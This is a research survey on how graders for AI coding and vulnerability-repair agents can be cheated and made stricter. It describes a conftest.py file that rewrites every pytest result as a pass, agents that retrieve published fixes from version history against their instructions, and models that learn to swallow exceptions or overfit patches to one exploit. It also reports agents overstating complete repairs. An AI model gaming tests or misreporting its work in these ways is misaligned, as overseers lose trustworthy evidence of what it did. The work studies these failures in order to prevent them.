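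The repaired verifiers were tested by telling the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry out exploits from public reports. The repairs cut its success rate from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. The KernelBench tasks share one verifier, so a repair made for one task protects the others, which may explain much of the difference.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attack benchmark harnesses with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark computes its scores, list the flaws, and build an exploit that earns the highest score without solving anything. It listed 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. The researchers did not demonstrate each flaw separately, and they note that some cannot be exploited alone. The strongest evidence is one working exploit per benchmark, which had to run through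 the official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model under test. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the exploit earned a near-perfect score.

For SWE-bench Verified, the exploit was a nine-line `conftest.py` file, which the test runner pytest loads automatically. The file rewrites every test's result as a pass. The harness restores the official test files before grading but leaves new files in place. Better tests would not stop the exploit, because the submitted code controls the reported results.

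Patching stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the patched benchmarks again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of them. The others had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process. On the four better-designed benchmarks, up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the hackable share below 10%. Newer benchmarks can be harder to hack from the start. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan asked a model specifically for harness attacks, and the only one that worked bypassed a check on a mathematical proof.

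### What models submit when nobody asks them to cheat

All these attackers were told to cheat, and it is fair to reply that most passing patches are not hacks. Rajan's own figures support this. He probed 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on DeepSWE's public leaderboard. Of these, 542 behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, but a strict review by models confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2, 4 of 142 passing runs were wrong.

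*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) more directly measures models' tendency to cheat. Its tasks offer shortcuts, such as a stray file containing the answers, but an honest solution is always available and the instructions don't mention cheating. The 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, took a shortcut in between 0% and 13.9% of runs. Removing the easy shortcuts cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing the number of tasks solved. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence that a model won't cheat on harder ones.

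Yao and colleagues got a much more worrying result with TestJack, which audits each accepted submission. An agent splits the task description into requirements and looks for one that the submission may violate. It then writes a test that must pass on the reference solution and fail on the submission. A reviewing agent, using only the task description, discards tests that check for more than the description requires. On five benchmarks, TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions (34.4%). The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though the SWE-Marathon figure is based on only 28 submissions to two tasks. DeepSWE accounted for 80% of the refutations.

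On DeepSWE, TestJack rejected 43.5% of passing submissions and Rajan's audit rejected 0.9%. The two audits examined different models and submissions, but that is unlikely to account for most of the gap. TestJack runs a whole agent session on each submission and counts any missed requirement, including an unstated one if most of the models inferred it. Rajan ran a single script per patch and needed three model verdicts to call a difference wrong, so 0.9% is a lower bound. TestJack's figure depends on models judging what a description requires, and Yao and colleagues classed 29 of the 113 DeepSWE descriptions as ambiguous. They leave out the failures they attribute to ambiguity, but the rule that separates those from real errors relies on how many models miss the requirement.

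Most of the submissions TestJack refutes are not necessarily hacks. A submission that overlooks a case fails in the same way as one that games the test, and Yao and colleagues make no claim about intent. An example from Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. The task was to move readers' notes from one book record to another, keep both notes where two conflict, and report how many moves failed. The submitted code abandons the whole update whenever there is a conflict and always reports one failure. It passes because the official test contains only one conflicting note, for which one failure is the correct count.

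### Graders that replay an exploit

A grader that replays one proof of concept is in the same position as the Open Library test. Nearly all the tasks in these audits are ordinary software or command-line work, and none of BenchJack's ten benchmarks concerns vulnerability repair. No published audit appears to attack a vulnerability-repair grader in the way described here.

Some work comes close to auditing the graders but attacks the patches or the repair agents instead. *P2Patch* reports that 41% of its repair runs produced a patch that blocked the exploit it was built against but later failed to block another exploit of the same flaw. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests agents with 750 bug reports written to trick them into adding malicious code.

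Researchers have also audited graders that test whether agents can write exploits. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines all 1,507 tasks of CyberGym, which compares how an agent's exploit behaves on the vulnerable and the fixed program. The audit checks whether each task's description, chosen patch and supplied program versions all concern the same flaw. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists results from an outside audit of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. That audit estimated that the success rate for SQL attacks fell from about 29% to about 7% after a fix to the grader. Repair graders also have to determine whether an exploit worked, but they pass a patch when the exploit fails. If a repair grader wrongly reports that an exploit failed, a bad patch passes.

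An attacker who had the exploit could almost always fool a replay-only grader, because a patch that rejects only that one input would pass. Existing tests are unlikely to catch such a patch, since few of them use inputs that resemble an attack. The hackability rate would then be close to 100% whatever the attacker's skill, so it would be of little use for comparing tasks. An audit would be more informative if the attacker saw only the vulnerability description and not the exploit, or if the grader also ran held-out exploits.

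Confirming the hacks would be easier in one respect than it was for Rajan, because no model has to judge a patch when a sanitizer reports an error on the patched program but not on the reference version. Finding fixes that break the program's behaviour would still require comparing outputs.

Agents can also attack the harness of an exploit grader, because the sanitizer runs inside the program that the agent has just edited. A patch could switch the sanitizer off or redirect its output. *CyberDual* (2026), a benchmark in which AI reviewers try to catch vulnerabilities that AI attackers plant in code, guards against this in two ways. A supervisor process that the program cannot alter reads the crash signal from the operating system, and the grader scans the reviewer's edits for attempts to disable or divert the sanitizer. A limitation stated in the paper is that the grader doesn't check whether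 the code still works, so a reviewer can score a catch by deleting functionality. *CWE-bench* (2026), which plants vulnerabilities in real projects and asks agents to find and fix them, checked that every grader rejects the published upstream fix, so agents get no credit for retrieving it.

The reply that few passing patches are hacks probably holds for security repair too, but it is less reassuring because an agent can write an overfitted fix without trying to cheat. Rajan sampled accepted training patches, all graded by test suites, and found that 2% to 10% were wrong. Re-scoring found far higher shares of wrong patches in PatchBench and PVBench, where nobody had told the agents to cheat, although the flaws in PatchBench were selected to be hard.

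## What models learn when a weak check is the reward

None of the training projects described below ran the experiment outlined earlier, which would train one copy of a model on replay and another on a stricter check, then compare their repairs of new flaws. The closest projects either used imitation to teach a model to repair vulnerabilities or used reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. Cost is part of the reason. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built more than 1,000 vulnerability tasks, each with software that a model can run and edit. They say that keeping thousands of these environments running was too expensive for reinforcement learning, so they fine-tuned a model on a stronger model's attempts instead.

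### Imitating a stronger model's repairs

CVE-Factory is a pipeline of Claude agents that turns a published CVE entry into a task. The agents build a container with the vulnerable software and write a reference fix, a set of functional tests and a set of tests that attack the flaw. A script then confirms that the attack succeeds before the fix and fails after it, and that the functional tests pass both times. The finished task's grader therefore applies both halves of the replay rule.

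To collect training examples, Luo and colleagues recorded Claude Opus 4.5 using Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal open-source agent framework, to attempt the training tasks. They don't mention discarding failed attempts. In the same framework, Opus 4.5 passed 41% of the tasks in LiveCVEBench, a benchmark of 190 recent vulnerabilities built with the same pipeline, and 32% of those in PATCHEVAL. If it did about as well on the training tasks, and they kept the failures, most of the examples ended in a patch that failed its tests. In that case, the tests had little influence on what the student model learned.

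The student was Qwen3-32B, an open model. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed on the two vulnerability benchmarks and on Terminal-Bench, which covers general command-line work.

| Model | LiveCVEBench | PATCHEVAL | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 5.29 | 5.66 | 12.50 |
| after 4,000 attempts at general terminal tasks | 21.69 | 14.62 | 27.50 |
| after 3,000 attempts at vulnerability tasks | 31.05 | 19.81 | 31.25 |
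| after 4,000 attempts at vulnerability tasks | 35.79 | 23.58 | 28.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the teacher | 41.27 | 32.08 | 48.75 |

Training on vulnerability tasks raised the student's score on LiveCVEBench by 30.5 points, while the same number of attempts at tasks that were not about vulnerability repair raised it by 16.4. Much of what the student learned was how to work as an agent. Before training, it took about 16 steps per task and submitted its patch without checking it. Afterwards it took about 58 steps and ran tests along the way. The vulnerability tasks added another 14 points, though they were more varied than the general set, which had only 400 tasks.

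The tasks were of uneven quality. In a trial on 554 CVEs from 2025, 499 passed all the pipeline's own checks, but 187 of those failed a manual review. In 94 cases the agents had built a mock-up instead of using the real software, often because the source was no longer available. Other tasks left the fix in the environment, or had tests that searched the source code for a pattern without running an attack. Luo and colleagues describe no such review for the training tasks. A pattern-matching test is an even weaker check than exploit replay, because a patch can pass it just by containing the right text.

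Where the tests do run attacks, they often run several. For example, CVE-2021-21384 is a flaw in shescape, a JavaScript library that makes text safe to use in a shell command. An attacker could bypass the escaping with a null character. PATCHEVAL's reference fix removes null characters in the library's Unix code but leaves the Windows code unchanged. CVE-Factory's tests cover both systems, and the reference fix failed three of them. The student's score on LiveCVEBench is therefore stronger evidence than a score from replaying a single exploit. But it doesn't distinguish patches that blocked only some attacks from patches that did nothing, so we can't tell from it whether training made overfitted fixes more or less common.

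### Selecting examples with attack tests

In *AuraForge*, by contrast, tests determined which attempts the student learned from. The tasks were to rebuild features rather than repair flaws. The developers removed a feature from a real project, gave an agent a description of it, and graded the agent's version with functional tests and with security tests that it never saw. Each feature had once contained a vulnerability, which a careless rewrite could easily reintroduce.

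Two agents write the security tests. The first reads only the public record of the old vulnerability, not the code. It states what an attacker must never be able to achieve, such as getting a page to include a script that a browser would run. It then lists ways to achieve this through different inputs, encodings and parts of the program. It deliberately leaves out possible defences, because naming one would steer the tests towards it.

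The second agent works inside the vulnerable project and turns each attack into a test that checks for the attack's effect. A page can therefore pass by either redirecting an unauthorised visitor or refusing the visitor. The developers keep a set of tests only if at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one.

In a comparison on 2,450 agent solutions that worked, the synthesized tests and the tests that maintainers had written for the same vulnerabilities each caught about 98% of the vulnerable solutions. The maintainers' tests also rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, mostly because they required some detail of the original fix, while the synthesized tests rejected 2.8%. On 33 of the 183 tasks for which an agent had written a secure solution, the maintainers' tests rejected every secure solution, so a developer who used them as a filter would get no examples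 from those tasks.

The 98% is probably a little too high. When the two sets of tests agreed, the developers assumed they were right, so a vulnerable solution that both accepted counted as secure. The maintainers' tests are known to have missed 30 vulnerable solutions, and in 23 of those the test had tried only one input or one path through the code. Exploit replay has the same weakness, which was rare here, but these agents didn't know which attack they would face. A repair agent usually has the exploit and can rerun it until it stops working, so it is much more likely to produce a patch that blocks only that input.

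The developers used attempts by DeepSeek v4.1 Flash as training data because they contained more reasoning than Muse Spark's. Before the test filter, DeepSeek had 2,218 valid attempts. Of these, 594 passed both the functional and the security tests, and they came from 300 of the 679 tasks. The developers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on these attempts and a second copy on attempts selected by the maintainers' tests. They then tested both copies on 268 new tasks, 186 in Python and 82 in JavaScript or TypeScript.

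| Qwen3.5-4B | Working solutions | Working and secure solutions |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 34 | 4 |
| trained on attempts selected by maintainers' tests | 68 | 14 |
| trained on attempts selected by synthesized tests | 82 | 18 |

Averaged over the two groups of tasks, training with the synthesized tests raised the function score by 19.7 percentage points and the security score by 6.2, while training with the maintainers' tests raised them by 14.9 and 4.4. The difference in security is four tasks out of 268, which could easily be chance. The copy trained with the synthesized tests also had more tasks to learn from, because only 431 of the training tasks had maintainers' tests.

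Most of the improvement was in writing code that works. The share of working solutions that were also secure rose from 12% before training to 21% with one filter and 22% with the other, about the level of much larger models on the same tasks. Filtering for security seems to have helped, but the choice of tests made no visible difference to that share.

The maintainers' tests in this comparison were also too strict, which excludes good examples but doesn't let in bad ones. Exploit replay is risky for the opposite reason, that it can accept bad fixes. The experiment did not include a third copy trained on all the working solutions, secure or not, which would have been a closer parallel to a weak security check.

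### When the agent finds the published answer

An agent can also recover the published fix. *AuraForge* measured how often this happened in 5,174 runs by 26 combinations of agent and model on SusVibes, an earlier benchmark of the same kind. The instructions prohibited looking up the original implementation, but the agents had network access and the project's full version history. Agents found and used the original code in 16% of the runs, and the rate reached 40% for one model.

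To count these cases, the developers first checked every command the agents had issued against a set of rules, which flagged about a quarter of the runs. A language model then read each flagged run and decided whether the agent had seen the answer. Listing only the titles of old commits didn't count as seeing it.

Most of the agents that looked up the answer found it in the version history. Hiding the commits that contained the original code didn't help in early trials, because the feature had usually developed over many commits and the agents used the remaining ones. Other agents found a copy of the finished package on disk, in one case among the Python packages that the agent's own framework had installed. These copies remain because developers usually build the container from the repaired version of the project, so that everything installs properly, and then roll back the source code.

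To fix this, the developers deleted the entire history, searched each container for files matching the original code, and blocked network and package downloads while the agent worked. For a vulnerability in the Python library requests, they also had to remove the package installer pip, which includes its own copy of requests.

Xiaomi saw the same behaviour in ordinary bug repair while developing *MiMo-V2.6*. Asked to fix a bug in pytest, the model installed a newer version of pytest and read the fix from its source code. In other tasks it downloaded the repaired file from GitHub or read the discussion of the original bug report. Xiaomi's developers removed leftover files and later commits and cut off the network. They kept the older history. This is safer in bug repair than in AuraForge's tasks, because a bug's fix comes after the version that the agent receives, while the feature removed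 in AuraForge's tasks had been in the code for years.

They then used a separate "hack agent" to look for remaining leaks, and repeatedly cleaned up what it found until it no longer succeeded in any environment. They also wrote training examples in which the model notices its own shortcut, explains what is wrong with it and continues properly. During reinforcement learning, any attempt that a grading model confirmed as a hack got a reward of zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout, though the true share of hacks could be higher because the grading model may have missed some.

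Developers who train by imitation can remove such attempts afterwards. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) takes its coding tasks from merged code changes that included tests. A task qualifies only if the tests fail before the change and pass after it, each time in a fresh container. Its security tasks require working attacks on vulnerable software, so its security gains are in attacking programs and provide little evidence about repairing them.

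Li and colleagues then audited the attempts that had passed. Fixed rules recorded any access to the version history, the network or the grader. Language models judged whether the agent had used a leaked answer or tampered with the grader, and whether the evidence supported its final claims. The audit accepted 85% of the successful attempts, sent 9% for further review and rejected 6%. Only the strongest available model judged reliably, and the audit cost considerably more than generating the attempts.

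The 6% is close to the shares of wrong fixes that Rajan's audit found in released training data, but the two figures measure different things. An audit for leaks and tampering would accept a patch that puts a guard at the crash site, as long as the agent wrote it itself and ran the tests. A stricter exploit test would still reward a copied fix, because copied fixes are usually correct.

### Rewards that avoid running the exploit

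Most reinforcement learning for vulnerability repair has avoided execution because, as noted earlier, executable checks are scarce. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, add that language models are poor substitutes as judges, because they often can't tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. The reward in SeCuRepair therefore measures how closely a patch resembles the human fix. A patch that doesn't parse as valid code scores 0, and any other patch gets

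$$R=\tfrac14\left(\text{BLEU}+\text{Sim}_{\text{AST}}+\text{Sim}_{\text{DFG}}+\text{Sim}_{\text{CFG}}\right).$$

BLEU counts shared runs of tokens. The other terms compare the two versions' syntax trees, how values flow between variables, and the possible orders of execution.

Yang and colleagues wanted to reward structure because earlier repair models had learned superficial patterns. When they renamed the local variables in the vulnerable functions, which doesn't change what the code does, those models failed to produce a valid patch in 40% to 70% of cases. One model repaired a function correctly but produced something irrelevant after they renamed the variable `plenbytes` to `nbytes`.

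This reward involves no exploit, so it can't teach a model to fit one. But like the similarity scores described earlier, it would probably give a high score to an unchanged copy of the vulnerable function. SeCuRepair reports improvements over earlier systems of 37% on one dataset and 34% on another, measured in CodeBLEU, which compares much the same features as the reward. In a human evaluation, SeCuRepair performed on par with GPT-4o. Neither result shows whether the patched programs would withstand an attack.

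Another option is to run the code but use the developers' fix to interpret the result. CyberGym, for example, requires an agent's input to crash the vulnerable program but not the fixed one. Xiaomi rejected this as a training reward for the same kind of task because a valid input crashes both versions and earns no reward if the fix was incomplete, and because unrelated changes between the two versions can also alter the result. In either case, the model learns from a wrong verdict.

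A faulty reference fix causes the opposite error, as in the Copy Fail case, in a grader that judges patches, because a patch that repeats the developers' mistake can pass.

Xiaomi's own solution, which compares the type and location of the crash with a stored report, would not work for patches either, because a grader that only checked whether that crash was gone would accept a patch that moved it to another function.

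### Reinforcement learning with and without a second grader

*MiMo-V2.6* also contains the closest thing to a controlled comparison between a weak and a stronger reward. The comparison concerns ordinary coding, which made up 68% of the tasks in the model's reinforcement learning. Cybersecurity tasks made up 4% and required the model to trigger bugs.

In one experiment, Xiaomi's developers trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of the two models, on coding tasks alone. In one condition, only the tests determined the reward. In the other, a language model also graded the attempts at each task by comparing them with one another. It could use tools to read the project and run further tests. Among other things, it checked whether the approach suited the problem and whether the patch left anything out or had effects outside the task.

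Without the second grader, the model's attempts grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, which made it hard to keep improving the pass rate. With the grader, the pass rate was still rising after about 50 training steps.

The developers also reviewed the patches as a maintainer would. Models trained on tests alone increasingly wrote code that swallowed exceptions, catching an error and carrying on as if nothing had happened. They also relaxed validation checks, changed settings in ways that mattered only to the evaluation, and added code for hypothetical cases. Models trained with the second grader tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the task.

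Swallowing an exception can stop a crash without removing its cause, and a replay reward would encourage that. Relaxing a validation check can open a new vulnerability. But the developers give no counts from these reviews, and the reward came from ordinary tests, so the experiment suggests the direction of a weak reward's effect on a model but not its size. The experiment also changed more than the strictness of the check, because the second grader rewards tidiness as well as correctness.

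The details of the method suggest what such a grader could do for security patches. Xiaomi used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. The second grader gives each passing attempt *i* a quality factor *f<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, and the advantage *A<sub>i</sub>* becomes

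$$A_i'=\lambda f_i A_i,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sum_j A_j}{\sum_j f_j A_j},$$

where both sums run over the passing attempts. The factor *λ* keeps their total advantage the same, so whatever the weaker patches lose goes to the better ones. (In practice Xiaomi caps *λ*.)

Of ten patches in the proportions used earlier, three are correct, five are overfitted and two fail replay. The table gives the advantage of one patch of each type.

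| Treatment of the overfitted fixes | Correct | Overfitted | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| same reward as correct fixes | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| quality factor of 0.5 | +0.29 | +0.15 | −0.80 |
| reward set to zero | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With equal rewards, the five overfitted fixes receive a total of 1.0 and the three correct ones 0.6, so the model drifts towards the more common type, as in the earlier policy-gradient example. A quality factor of 0.5 changes the totals to 0.73 and 0.87, so correct fixes gain slightly. But each overfitted fix is still reinforced, and only a reward of zero discourages it.

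Xiaomi's grader sets a reward to zero only when it confirms that the model used a leaked or external answer. It would probably put an honest but overfitted security patch in the middle row, if it detected that the patch was worse.

Xiaomi's reward also penalises long attempts. On tasks where enough attempts succeed, a successful attempt loses some reward if it used many more tokens than the shorter successful attempts in its group. The penalty keeps the model from rambling, but in vulnerability repair it could favour the overfitted fix over the correct one, for the same reason as the token limit discussed earlier.

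### Leaky tests in ordinary coding

Researchers have also trained models on coding tasks whose tests are easy to cheat, with mixed results. Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to hack tests during training led models to misbehave in other ways. EleutherAI found that models learned such hacks slowly if at all. Rajan's audit cites a preregistered experiment that used GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The difference on held-out tests was only 0.20 points.

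These results don't have to conflict, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a hack that the model tries. In a group of 16 attempts, the size Xiaomi used, a hack that the model tries once in 1,000 attempts appears 1.6% of the time, and one that it tries once in 100 attempts appears 15% of the time. A model that rarely tampers with its tests may go through an entire training run without being rewarded for it, while a model that has already learned to tamper does so early and then repeats it.

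Models produce overfitted security fixes much more readily. On PatchBench, about 15% of Codex's patches blocked the known exploit but left the flaw open to another input. If every attempt had that chance of producing such a patch, 93% of groups would contain at least one. Experiments in which models were slow to discover hacks therefore offer little reassurance about exploit replay, because a model doesn't need to discover anything unusual to add a check where the program crashed.

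As earlier sections showed, stronger models find more holes in a grader but also write more correct fixes.

The strongest agents may learn almost nothing from replay. When every attempt in a group passes, GRPO gives none of them an advantage, and Xiaomi's training leaves such groups out. If an agent passed replay 97% of the time on every task, all 16 attempts in a group would pass about 61% of the time. In practice, the failures would cluster on a few hard tasks, so the share of all-passing groups would be even higher. Training would then continue mainly on the hard tasks, where overfitted fixes are likely to be more common.

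The share of tasks that can be cheated probably matters too. If it is small, real fixes earn most of the reward, and training puts little pressure on the model to cheat as a general habit. Exploit replay can be cheated in every task where a patch can block the known input with a narrow check, so it would reward the same shortcut across the whole training set.

It is less clear that overfitting would spread to other misbehaviour as Anthropic described, because the models in that work had learned to cheat. A guard at the crash site can be an honest mistake, and a model rewarded for it may learn only to stop its diagnosis too early. A model rewarded for recognising the exploit file would learn something much closer to the behaviour Anthropic studied.

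## Attacking the patched program again as a check

An exploit test stays the same while the agent changes the program, so a patch that passes the test once will always pass it. Another way to check a patch is to give the patched program to an attacker and ask for a different exploit of the same flaw.

### A path check without a separator

plexus-utils is a Java utility library that many parts of the Maven build system rely on. Its method `Expand.extractFile` unpacks archives. It used to join each file name in the archive to the path of the extraction directory and write to the result, wherever that was. An archive containing a file called `../escape.txt` could therefore write outside the directory, an attack known as zip slip.

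In 2016 the maintainers added a check that refuses a file unless its full path starts with the full path of the extraction directory. The check compares characters, and the directory's path doesn't end in a slash. A neighbouring directory whose name merely extends the right one therefore passes. Suppose the archive unpacks into `/tmp/x/target`:

| Name in the archive | Where the file lands | 2016 check | 2025 check |
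|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/notes.txt` | accepts | accepts |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | refuses | refuses |
| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | accepts | refuses |

The project closed the gap in November 2025 by comparing the file's path with the directory's path plus a separator. openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* lists GitHub's Copilot coding agent as the author of that change, which also added a 148-line test file. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the gap's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

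The 2016 fix would pass exploit replay because it stops the reported attack. A grader that used this fix as the reference patch would also miss the gap. The fuzzed exploit variants in PatchBench have the same limit, since they include only inputs that the reference patch stops.

### A loop of exploits and patches

The repair system in *P2Patch* has one agent that writes exploits and another that writes patches. An ordinary program runs their work in a container and decides what succeeded. The agents get a description of the flaw that covers the type of weakness, its place in the code and the route by which input reaches it. They don't get the CVE number, the official fix or any published exploit. A run proceeds as follows:

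1. The exploiting agent has three attempts to write an exploit that works on the vulnerable program. If none works, the run ends without a patch.
2. The patching agent edits the program until that exploit fails, with at most two corrections.
3. The exploiting agent attacks the patched program, looking for a different exploit of the same flaw.
4. If the new exploit works, it becomes a permanent requirement, and the patching agent must block both it and the original exploit. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to four times, or until the exploiting agent finds nothing.
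5. The controlling program replays every exploit collected so far and runs the project's tests. If a bypass from an earlier round works again, the program rejects the patch without allowing another correction.

An exploit that times out or fails to start counts as inconclusive, so a patch can't pass by breaking the test set-up. Two people then review each patch that passed, without knowing which model or configuration produced it.

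When the loop ends because the attacker has run out of ideas, this shows only that one attacker with one budget found nothing more. The developers therefore wrote two sets of held-out exploits by hand for their 101 CVEs, 60 in Java projects and 41 in C or C++:

- The **fix-closed** set has 324 exploits, between one and 14 for each CVE. Each works on the vulnerable version and fails on the officially fixed one.
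- The **residual** set has 66 exploits for the 40 CVEs whose official fix left a gap. Each works on both versions, as the `target_EVIL` path does.

A patch's coverage is the share of held-out exploits that it blocks. The developers average coverage over CVEs and count a CVE as zero if a run produced no accepted patch for it.

No official fix confirms that the remaining path belongs to the same flaw, so the residual set depends on human judgement. The projects' histories support many of these judgements. The developers traced 23 of the gaps and found that the maintainers had later closed 14, at a median of just over two years after the official fix. The other nine were still open in August 2026, and the developers reported them to the projects. Some of these may not be exploitable in practice, since an attacker may be unable to reach the affected library function.

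### What the loop added

The exploiting agent broke a patch in 41 of 101 runs (41%) and found 68 bypasses in all. The chance of finding another did not fall in later rounds (41%, 37%, 53% and 50%), though the last two figures are based on only 15 and eight runs. In four runs, the agent was still finding bypasses when it reached the four-round limit.

To see where the gains came from, the developers ran the same model with parts of the system removed. The table gives average coverage.

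| Held-out exploits | Description only | Plus one working exploit | Plus the attack loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix-closed (101 CVEs) | 78.1% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Residual (40 CVEs) | 42.1% | 47.1% | 62.5% |

Giving the patching agent one working exploit raised coverage by 0.027 on the fix-closed set (p = 0.29) and by 0.050 on the residual set (p = 0.50), but neither gain was statistically significant. Adding the attack loop produced significant further gains of 0.038 on the fix-closed set (p = 0.002) and 0.154 on the residual set (p = 0.016).

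On the fix-closed set, the two steps raised coverage by similar amounts, but the loop did so more consistently. The working exploit raised coverage for ten CVEs and lowered it for three, while the loop raised it for ten and lowered it for none. Two of the three losses were runs that scored zero because they ended without an accepted patch, although the patch written from the description alone had blocked every fix-closed exploit for those CVEs. The two zeros reduced the exploit step's average gain by about 0.02, and without them it would have added slightly more than the loop. They belong in the average because requiring a working exploit first can leave a run without a patch. Still, the main evidence for the loop is its gain on the residual set, which was three times that of the exploit step.

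In the third loss, having an exploit to work from led the agent to write a narrower patch. In hutool, another Java library, the patch written from the description blocked four of the five fix-closed exploits for a zip slip flaw. The agent that started from a working exploit closed only the path its exploit used, and its patch blocked one of the five. The exploiting agent then attacked this patch and found no way around it.

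The full system and the description-only version tied on most CVEs, 81 of 101 in the fix-closed set and 27 of 40 in the residual set. They tied on the plexus-utils flaw, for example, because the patch written from the description alone already blocked the `target_EVIL` path.

The loop found bypasses in 41 runs but raised coverage on at most 17 CVEs. In some of the other runs, the patch had already blocked every held-out exploit. Some bypasses may also share a cause. The system rejects exact repeats of earlier exploit commands, but it has no automatic check for whether a new exploit takes a different path or only re-encodes an old attack. The developers therefore treat 41% as an upper limit on the share of runs with a distinct new attack. If a re-encoded attack works, the program is still vulnerable, so the overlap matters more for counting holes than for judging the patch.

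The full system cost $2.09 per CVE, compared with $0.45 for the description-only version. Most of the gain in coverage came in the first two rounds, and the fourth added nothing.

All these runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the current frontier. With GLM 5.2, a more capable open model, coverage reached 92.1% and 79.5%, and the exploiting agent found a bypass in 47% of runs. The same model wrote and attacked the patches in each run, so a higher bypass rate could come from better attacks or worse patches.

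The held-out exploits can also be used to re-score other repair systems. LoopRepair, running on the same model, accepts a patch when the one crashing input it was given no longer crashes the program. Of its 29 accepted patches that the developers could score, 10 blocked every fix-closed exploit and 13 blocked none.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, found the same weakness in repairs of flaws that had no public fix for a model to remember. In five nonpublic environments, after the original exploit stopped working, another one succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%). An interval is a stretch of testing with no change to the code, and many cover unfinished work, so the 18% is not comparable with the 41%. The agents' own statements were a poor substitute for attacking the patch. Agents claimed a complete repair in 12 of the nonpublic runs,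 but graders gave nine of those less than full credit.

### Counterexamples as feedback for secure coding

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system that attacks code a model has just written. An attacking model writes scripts that call the new code with hostile input. A separate verifier decides whether each attack worked, based on what the program did when the script ran. It uses a crash check, then 21 fixed rules (one detects whether the script's text ended up inside a shell command), and finally a language model for unclear cases. Any confirmed violation goes back to the coding model with the input that caused it.

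Le and colleagues compared this feedback with three alternatives on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small security-critical tasks. GPT-5.4 mini had up to five rounds to improve its code under each type of feedback. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of programs that the feedback method classified as secure, and in the share that passed the benchmark's hidden functional and security tests.

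| Source of feedback | Considered secure | Passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, with a verifier that reads the execution record | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL, a tool that analyses code without running it | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model that reads the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attacker that also writes the expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

Running hostile input was not enough by itself, since the method in the bottom row also ran attacks. Its attacker had to predict the correct output for each attack, and the coding model changed its programs to match wrong predictions. P2Patch avoids this problem in a similar way, because its exploiting agent proposes attacks and the controlling program checks whether they worked.

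The gains were much smaller in full repositories. On SusVibes, the benchmark of security-sensitive features described in the last section, the feedback raised the share of tasks that passed the security tests by three to five percentage points, to between 17% and 25%.

Le and colleagues then used the attacks as a training reward. Their work comes closest to testing exploit-blocking as a reward, although the models were writing new code. They trained two small Qwen models with GRPO. Half of the reward was the share of unit tests passed, and the other half was a security score that differed between copies of the model. Writing fresh attacks at every training step would have taken a lot of compute, so an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a fixed set for each task before training began.

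After training with the fixed attacks as the reward, 68.7% of the larger model's programs passed the hidden functional and security tests, compared with 57.1% when the reward came from a static analyser and 54.5% when it came from a learned security model. In the smaller model, the analyser and learned-model rewards kept rising while the hidden test score eventually fell. The score held up better with the fixed attacks, reaching 49.3%. Combining the attacks with either of the other rewards raised the larger model's score to between 71% and 77%.

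This is encouraging for exploit-based rewards, but the conditions were easier than in repair. The model didn't have access to the exploits during training, whereas a repair agent usually does. Each task could also have several attacks, and no copy of the model was trained against just one, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the extra attacks helped. Le and colleagues warn that reusing the same attacks may lead the model to specialise in blocking them.

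### The loop as a training reward

Rewarding a patch only when an attacker, starting afresh on each attempt, fails to break it would be little better than replay if the attacker were weak. Le and colleagues tested four attacking models on code written by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 broke 20% of the programs with one attack each and 40% with 10 to 20 attacks each. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, broke 14% and 17%. With 10 to 20 attacks, a reward based on GPT-OSS-20B would therefore pass 83% of the programs, while one based on GPT-5.4 would pass 60%.

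In *P2Patch*, 22 of the 98 accepted patches still let at least one fix-closed exploit succeed after the loop had ended, which suggests how many bad patches this check would miss. The patch for a path traversal flaw in DependencyCheck, a tool that looks for vulnerable libraries, blocked only two of six held-out exploits, though the exploiting agent had found no bypass.

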